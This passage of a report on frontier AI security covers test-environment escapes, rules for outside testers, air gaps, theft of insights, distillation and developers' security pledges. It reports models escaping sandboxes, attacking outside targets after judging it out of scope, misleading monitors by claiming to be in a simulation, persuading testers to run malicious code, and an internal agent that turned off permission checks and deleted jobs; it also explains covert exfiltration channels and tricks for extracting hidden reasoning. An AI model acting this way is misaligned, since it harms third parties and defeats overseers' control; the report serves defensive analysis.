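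In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack them. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results suggest that a single software barrier won't contain a frontier model for long.

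### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of rules, which it says it also follows internally.

- **No internet by default.** The test runs in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The access keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
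- **Checks before testing.** Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation. They also have the model look for ways out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- **A solvable task.** Testers confirm that the model can complete the challenge by legitimate means.
- **Stated scope.** The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
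- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

The published accounts give a fair idea of which incidents each rule would have prevented.

| Rule | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | No, because the environments were already meant to be offline | Yes | No, because the sandbox had no direct access |
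| Checks before testing | Yes, if testers had checked every route out | No, because access was deliberate | Perhaps, if a supervised escape attempt had found the flaw |
| Solvable task | Perhaps some | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Stated scope | Probably the one with Claude Opus 4.7, perhaps others | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Live monitoring | Probably | Probably | Probably |

The check is the easiest of these rules to follow and would have helped Anthropic the most. A script that tries to contact a few outside addresses before each evaluation takes seconds to run. It would not have found OpenAI's flaw, because an ordinary test can't detect a route that opens only after a model exploits a zero-day.

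Impossible tasks contributed to several of the incidents. Before the breach, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, so no permitted solution seemed to exist. But some of its agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so making tasks solvable reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

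Stating the scope works better on some models than others. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead with it. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. At OpenAI, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task but carried on. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

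Live monitoring is the only rule that would probably have helped in every case, but the evidence comes from running monitors on incidents their designers already knew about. A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic found that one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's written claim to be in a simulation as true. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An alarm on network traffic is a useful backup because it detects connections to public addresses regardless of what the model writes.

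Monitoring can also make a model look less capable than it is by ending runs early. If a run involves 3,000 actions and the monitor stops one in every 10,000 harmless actions, about 26 percent of runs would end early. Testers could review those runs and restart them, but each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours.

The rules still let a tester use the internet when an evaluation needs it. For unreleased models, Anthropic and the tester would first have to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A test like AISI's could still happen, but with a person or an automated system monitoring it live.

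### Testing at a classified site

AISI is a government body, but it ran its hacking tests in an ordinary research environment without an air gap. The US nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have much stricter rules. They keep classified computing on networks with no connection to the internet, in buildings that only cleared staff may enter unescorted. Phones stay outside, staff track portable media, and a trained reviewer must check information for secrets before it moves to an unclassified system.

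Frontier models have already run in places like these. In 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment so that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, could test whether it revealed dangerous nuclear knowledge. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for research rather than safety testing.

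These sites attract testers mainly because of the knowledge held there. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. Only someone who knows how a nuclear weapon works can judge whether a model's answer would help build one, and US law forbids that person to share that knowledge with an uncleared engineer. The law also limits what the developer learns. The nuclear agency couldn't give Anthropic its secrets, so it supplied a list of risk indicators, which Anthropic used to build a filter for dangerous conversations.

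The case for a classified site is weaker for hacking tests, because the targets are usually ordinary commercial software and the knowledge is mostly public. Isolation also makes these tests less realistic. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use online services, so a model that can't do any of this may score lower than it would in real use. A low score could then lead the developer to choose too little protection. Testers can copy software libraries and reference material onto the isolated network, but the copies go out of date and can't cover the whole internet. If the imitation is crude, the model may also detect that its targets aren't real.

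Tools and computing power are further obstacles. Running hundreds of long tests in parallel takes a lot of AI chips, which the site has to own or keep free. Its security officers also have to approve the developer's software before it can run. When something breaks, the engineers who understand the model may not have clearance to investigate.

Delay is probably the biggest drawback. A US security clearance commonly takes months, and developers now release new models every few months, so a test that starts after the paperwork is done would often examine a model that has already been replaced. Governments can avoid some of this delay by keeping cleared staff and approved machines ready, which any regular testing programme would require anyway.

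Even routine precautions with portable media can disrupt a lab's work. In 2004 Los Alamos halted nearly all its work when two classified disks seemed to be missing, and some activities didn't resume for months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only created barcodes for them.

For most hacking tests, a separate network with its own copies of software looks like the best compromise. It would have prevented the attacks on outside organisations in all the cases above, if nothing on it, including the package service, could reach the internet. An air gap makes sense for a model that keeps getting past software barriers, and a classified site makes sense for tests that involve secrets.

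### How well do air gaps hold?

In most known failures of air gaps, a person carried something across. Stuxnet is believed to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium plant. In 2008 a worm on a flash drive got into the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. Two years later Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto discs and took them out of the building.

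Air gaps are still useful despite these cases, largely because they make attacks difficult. Stuxnet's makers spent years on it and couldn't steer it once it was inside, so they had to program every step in advance. An air gap protects less well against a model under test, because the model is already inside and can adapt to what it finds there. The air gap still keeps the model away from outside systems, but it doesn't reduce the damage the model could do to machines on the same network.

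In laboratory experiments, researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers without any cable or drive. Much of this work comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Malware on the isolated machine varies a signal that a nearby receiver can detect, such as heat, sound, light or radio noise. The speeds below are the highest the researchers reported for four of these methods.

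| Signal | Top speed | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a computer next to it | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Radio noise from memory chips | 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 254 years |
| Hard-drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Under a tenth of a second | 63 years |

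Even if a thief compressed the model to one bit per weight, the fastest of these methods would take about eight years to transmit it. Thousands of machines could transmit at once, but each would need its own receiver within range, and their signals might interfere.

These channels therefore mainly threaten keys and other small secrets. In an ordinary theft, the attacker first has to get malware onto the isolated machine, which is usually the hard part, but a model in a hacking test may run its own code there from the start. It would still need a receiver, so banning phones and other electronics removes much of the risk, and shielded walls remove most of the rest. Nobody has publicly reported a model using such a signal to send a message out of an air-gapped site.

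The people at the site are harder to shield, because someone has to read the results. AISI's agents tried to persuade real people to run malicious code, and a model behind an air gap could try the same on its testers. A site can reduce this risk by releasing only scores and plain text, and by never running files written by the model on outside machines.

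## What can be taken even if the weights never leave?

A developer could lose much of what makes its weights valuable even if no copy ever left its guarded building. Its staff know how they built the model and could share that knowledge, and its customers can save the model's answers and train another model on them.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic insights include new architectures, better ways to clean training data and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Knowledge of which ideas failed is also worth stealing, because it saves a competitor from trying them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing to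 get the same result. Stealing the newer methods would remove that handicap, so they are especially useful to a company that can't buy enough chips.

Some of the most valuable insights are among the easiest to take. The attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight is also often in several places at once, such as code on a laptop, a design document, a slide and the heads of everyone who worked on it. A company can keep weights off laptops, but it can't easily do the same with the ideas its researchers are working on.

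Of the 44 attack routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for insights, 38 carry over from weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets

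The recorder hidden behind OpenAI's television couldn't have captured a model's weights, but it could have captured executives discussing how to train one. Some of the older routes also matter more for insights than for weights. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, vibrating in the sound waves.

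### Five levels for guarding insights

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and their measures supplement those for weights. A developer may still choose a lower level for its insights than for its weights. The main method of protecting insights is compartmentalisation, as in US intelligence work.

| Level | How the company divides up knowledge | Examples of other new measures |
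|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No requirement | Intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists | No personal devices or portable drives for research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Soundproof rooms, travel rules, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work, living quarters on site |

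Suppose a team at an ISL3 company finds a better way to train models on long calculations. The company gives the project a codeword and keeps a list of people who may know about it, each of whom signs a separate confidentiality agreement. Documents carry sensitivity labels and watermarks. Software restricts where staff can copy files, limits clipboard use and screenshots, and monitors for unusual behaviour. Staff clear their desks, security officers make spot checks, and nobody outside can see in through the windows.

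These measures would have hindered Linwei Ding, who copied text from Google's files into a notes app. They would do much less against someone who read the same files and remembered the important parts.

Security also starts to get in the way of research at ISL3. An idea from people working on data may be what the architecture team needs, but the two teams may not be allowed to discuss it. AI researchers are used to talking openly about their work, so a stranger's technical questions at a conference seem normal. When researchers leave, the company can take back their laptops and remind them of their agreements, but the researchers may not realise that something they know is secret. A competitor can then get the insight by hiring them.

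A developer can reduce the damage to research by protecting only the insights that are likely to stay valuable. Other insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before another company finds the same thing or something better.

The experts behind the levels broadly agreed on the need for compartments and on the first two levels, but disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the lost productivity. Only one of the 20 experts was listed as an AI researcher, so the levels are probably a better guide to how spies work than to how much the restrictions would hamper a research team.

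### How answers become training data

Distillation is a normal way to make a small, cheap model from a large one, but it is disputed when a company distills someone else's model without permission. Anthropic describes several such campaigns against Claude, which together show the main steps.

1. **Getting access.** Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Companies there use proxy services called "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.
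2. **Choosing questions.** The company sends tasks that exercise the skills it wants, such as long programming jobs. It may also use real requests. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers thought they were using Kimi.
3. **Collecting answers.** Software saves each question with the answer and, if possible, the reasoning that led to it.
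4. **Cleaning.** Another model grades the answers, removes bad ones and puts the rest into a standard format. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, put 770,609 exchanges through a cleaning program in ten days, and used Claude itself to do the cleaning.
5. **Training.** The company adjusts the weights of its own model, the "student", so that it becomes more likely to produce the "teacher" model's answer, token by token. With enough examples, the student also gets better at questions that aren't in the collection.

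The collection of answers can be quite small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that started with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Reasoning is worth more than answers because it shows the student model how to solve similar problems. A student trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem learns little that it can use elsewhere, while the working shows it how to divide up the problem, test an idea and correct a mistake. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation analyst quoted by TechRadar, says that getting a model to give the right output is comparatively easy, but "teaching it the reasoning behind the answer is much harder."

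Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the full version hidden. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for revealing the full version, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that came with each answer, started a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the full reasoning.

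An outbound limit can't stop any of this, because the stolen material is the same text that the limit has to let through for customers. The service in the earlier example produces a million tokens a second. If each training example is 2,000 tokens long, a set of 10,750 amounts to about 22 seconds of that service's output. Checking the answers for hidden data doesn't help either, because they contain only what the model was supposed to write.

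Developers have to look for suspicious customers instead. Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, blocks requests that look like distillation and asks some users to prove their identity. But a company can buy saved conversations from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, without opening an account. One developer's defences may also just shift the copying to another developer's models. When Zhipu found it too hard to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, it switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker.

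US export controls don't currently cover distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". An API is the connection that customers' software uses to send requests.

### The accusation and the reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement".

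They recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a training set without alerting the company collecting it, but they would also harm any customer the developer wrongly suspected.

The advisory contains at least one mistake about dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models later in 2025.

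Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and calls this the largest distillation attack it has measured. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 4 percent of what the example service produces in three months. Euronext reports an earlier count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Only Anthropic can see all of this traffic, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

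Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June accusation. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It accused the US of double standards and of trying to protect a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had made a similar argument about Moonshot's Kimi K3, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

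The ministry is right that both sides do this. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's article, reports that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs a false identity to use them. The ministry objected to American companies' geographic restrictions but did not answer the claims about stolen cards and fake accounts.

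It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time.

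### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

One argument against expensive weight security is that competitors will catch up anyway. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, according to DW. US agencies accuse Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's answers, not of stealing its weights. If a competitor can get that close through distillation and its own research, a developer might spend years on an SL5 building to protect something its competitors will soon have.

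The usual reply is that a stolen model is available immediately and has no safeguards. The first point is strong, because a thief with enough chips could be running the complete model within days, while someone distilling it has to collect its answers, train a second model on them and accept that the copy will lack some of the original's abilities.

A thief can remove a stolen model's safety training, and Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. Its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. Locking up a dangerous model's weights therefore gives only partial protection if anyone can buy its answers.

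| | Stolen weights | Stolen insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The complete model | A better way to build models | Some of the model's skills |
| What the taker still needs | Chips to run it | Chips, data and engineers for training | A student model and chips to train it |
| Can it reach a model nobody outside can use? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How long it stays useful | Until better models replace it | Possibly several generations of models | Until better models replace it |

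Weight security matters most for models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic found no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A developer may use a model like that for its own research for months, during which a competitor could get the model's abilities only by stealing the weights or learning how to build it. Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier. The thief could ask unlimited questions, read all of the reasoning and see the probability of every possible next token, which gives a student model more information than the chosen token alone. Studying the weights can also reveal some of the developer's insights.

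The balance also depends on who the thief is. A criminal group can't do much with a training method because it has no large cluster or research team, but it might be able to run a stolen model on rented chips. A leading AI company could use the method in every later model it builds, so a good insight may be worth more to it than any single set of weights. Thiergart adds that even if China caught up, other states with strong hacking abilities would still have reasons to attack.

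The catch-up argument does reduce the value of weight security. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its closest rival. If nothing else leaks, preventing theft of the weights protects all nine months. If leaked insights and distillation have already cut the lead to four months, the same expensive building protects only four. That may be too little to justify SL5 for a chatbot that millions of people already use, but it could easily be enough for an unreleased model that can automate AI research, since whoever has it could use those months to get further ahead.

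## How secure are the leading developers now, and what have they promised?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals away from their weights, but not a determined state. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of the two companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Neither has reached SL4, the lowest level designed to withstand states.

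### How solid are the December ratings?

The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect themselves. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

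Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious because an outsider can't check whether a company has found every copy of its weights or who can open them. But lack of access could make a rating too high or too low, since an outsider can miss flaws as well as controls. In Faisal's account, Anthropic didn't name a level that it considered correct. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

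The ratings roughly match an earlier estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article by attacksurfaceai, which puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3. The agreement may mean little if both estimates rely on the same public information.

RAND estimated in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, which come largely from the SL3 benchmark, within about a year if they prioritized them. If the December ratings are right, two of the best-funded developers still haven't quite finished two and a half years later.

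A break-in at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some direct evidence of the company's security. Researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into its systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They were doing security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The team had three people, according to the headline of CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), well under the ten professionals in RAND's OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 should withstand.

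The break-in reached code, which suggests that OpenAI's outer defences were weaker than they should have been. It doesn't show that the researchers could have taken a model's weights, because the protection around the weights should hold even against someone who has the source code. RAND's testers at SL3 start with the system's source code for this reason.

### What Anthropic says about its own security

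Anthropic's own statements largely agree with the outside rating. In August 2026, it published a risk report covering February to July. According to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new zero-days from their scope, and says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

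ASL-3 and SL3 are different scales, so the December rating alone doesn't show whether a company is keeping an ASL-3 promise. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A company that missed SL3 only because of weak controls on sophisticated insiders could still be keeping an ASL-3 promise, but it would be breaking that promise if a crime syndicate could steal its weights. Neither Faisal nor Mehta reports which SL3 requirements the two companies miss.

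Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights in the August report. Three are the outbound limits, two-person approval and approved-software rules that it announced in 2025. The other seven are:

- hardware security keys for logging in
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where in the cloud staff may store data
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separate network segments
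- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Several of these controls would hinder attacks that start with a stolen login token. A thief with a token for a privileged account could use it for at most an hour and only from an approved location. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so readers can't tell which have known gaps.

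Anthropic expects its models to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as the company restricts other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

Anthropic also disclosed some failures. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. The key let them use several models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the weights.

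A case inside Anthropic is more worrying for weight security. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. If the agent had read something instead of deleting it, Anthropic might not have noticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. By the end of August, it had also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of agents.

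### The push that began in April

Anthropic's security team decided in early April 2026 that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running more autonomous agents than existing controls could handle. Anthropic says the effort to fix this took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

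Anthropic reports that it reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating, and it monitors individual machines more closely for unexpected behaviour. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

A developer needs to block traffic by default and also cap the traffic it allows. Malware on a cluster usually needs to contact its owner for instructions, and a default block prevents this unless the malware finds an approved route. A cap limits how much data can leave by approved routes, including pieces of the weights that a thief hides in answers to customers.

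These are the right kinds of measures for SL3, and moving 150 engineers suggests the company is serious. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts lost access or whether there are exceptions to the block. It also admits that the effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

### From a promise to a recommendation

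Anthropic has loosened its policy on what it must do before it can continue. Under an earlier version, it could deploy or store a model that had crossed a capability threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If it couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3. The list included regular searches for listening devices and intruders, an end to permanent access to the weights, and decoys such as fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so any access is a strong sign of an intruder or a dishonest employee.

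On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the promise. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 must protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The timing looks bad because it gives the impression that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard.

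Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). On weapons, it worried mainly that many people would get an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For models that can do AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

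The argument about weapons doesn't account for how much damage one insider could do by stealing the weights and posting them online. Everyone would have an unguarded model at once, and the company couldn't fix the problem afterwards, as it could with a jailbreak. Having few potential thieves makes such a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the damage.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and put security roughly in line with SL4 among the industry recommendations. It recommends this level for models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

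In the July version, Anthropic meets this research threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. It therefore recommends about SL4 for a capability it expects to have soon, while outside reviewers place its security at or just below SL3.

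Even SL4 may be too low for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic wants developers of such models to show that theft won't help even groups backed by the strongest states to cause a catastrophe. But RAND designed SL4 only for ordinary state operations, and these models would be obvious targets for a top-priority operation. Anthropic does leave room for more than SL4, since its recommendation depends on who the strongest plausible attackers are.

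Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. At the research threshold, it also promises to complete "moonshot" projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It said in April 2026 that it had launched the moonshot projects. These are research projects, so completing one might show only that an idea doesn't work.

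### Is the reason for the change a good one?

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

The argument applies best to weight security when several developers have similar models. A state that can steal an equally good model from a less secure competitor gains little from breaking into Anthropic, so much of the money spent on preventing the break-in would be wasted. The argument is much weaker for a model that no competitor can match, because whether a thief gets that capability depends on the developer's own security.

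Anthropic's policy partly allows for this difference. The company promises to delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that only it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can make equally strong arguments.

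Neither condition is likely to apply soon. Several companies have models of similar strength, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it is alone. And since it believes that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated state attackers, it can hardly conclude that all its competitors have contained the risk. The promise to delay therefore does not cover the current race. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

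*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi, concludes that the new version of the policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The post argues that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides what counts as a good argument, and that a company with enough at stake can always convince itself. In the July version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on each risk report. If the case for continuing depends heavily on competitors being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

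The criticism is fair about SL4 but too broad for the policy as a whole. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 for the weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But that minimum does not require protection against the attackers who matter most for the strongest models.

### What the other developers promise

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with policies that other companies published in 2025. Developers revise these documents often, so some details may have changed. These are the companies' own policies, so "binding" means only that a company has made the commitment regardless of what its competitors do.

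| Developer | Capability that triggers the level | Level named | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, against non-state attackers | Yes |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | No, but at least ASL-3 is |
| Anthropic | Replacing its researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Roughly SL4 | No, but the security projects are |
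| OpenAI | "High" capability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Its own "High" standard | Yes, with an exception |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability, such as fully automated AI research | A standard it had not yet written | Halt development until it has one |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | SL2 | No, a recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress, such as a doubling | SL3 | No, a recommendation |
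| Google DeepMind | Automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | No, a recommendation |
| Meta | Significant help with a catastrophic attack, or being what makes one possible | No level, only protection against hacking and theft | Yes, with a qualification |
| xAI | None | No RAND level, but protection against motivated non-state thieves | The company says it is already in place |
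| Leading Chinese developers | Mostly none published | None | No |

None of these companies has unconditionally promised SL4. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic made the same argument, Google DeepMind said that some protections do society much less good unless every developer adopts them. Google and Anthropic also agree on roughly SL4 for automated AI research. For weapons, Google recommends only SL2, while Anthropic promises something closer to SL3.

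OpenAI's rule for its "Critical" level is the strictest on paper, because it says it will stop developing a model until it has written a suitable standard. But OpenAI would write that standard itself, and could end the halt by publishing a weak one. It may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly. This exception resembles Anthropic's reasoning.

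For models in its most dangerous category, Meta promises to stop development and to protect the model as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could use "commercially practicable" to excuse almost any gap, since most SL4 and SL5 measures are commercially burdensome. xAI says it has already achieved its level of protection but doesn't tie any higher level to a more capable model, so its policy isn't graded.

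Many Chinese developers publish their weights, but they still have to protect a model during the months before release, and some keep their best models closed. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. These mention secure infrastructure, but they don't link the strength of security to what a model can do.

### Why outsiders can check so little

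Developers have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of weak points would help an attacker. But the same secrecy also protects companies with poor security. Anthropic's six redacted caveats could be minor technicalities or serious weaknesses, and readers of the public version of the report can't tell which.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers get a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, including whether they agree with the redactions. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the redactions stop an outsider from meaningfully judging the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Since Anthropic says it has met the threshold on the basis of future models, the requirement may soon apply for the first time.

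Such a review may still reveal little about how secure the weights are. Anthropic requires reviewers to have expertise in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but not in breaking into networks. It promises to show them a report and try to answer their questions, without promising to let them test its systems. A separate, roughly annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

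Employees can also act as a check, because they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive the full risk report. In July 2026, it changed this to at least 200 people, because some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter control. This is sensible protection against insiders, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

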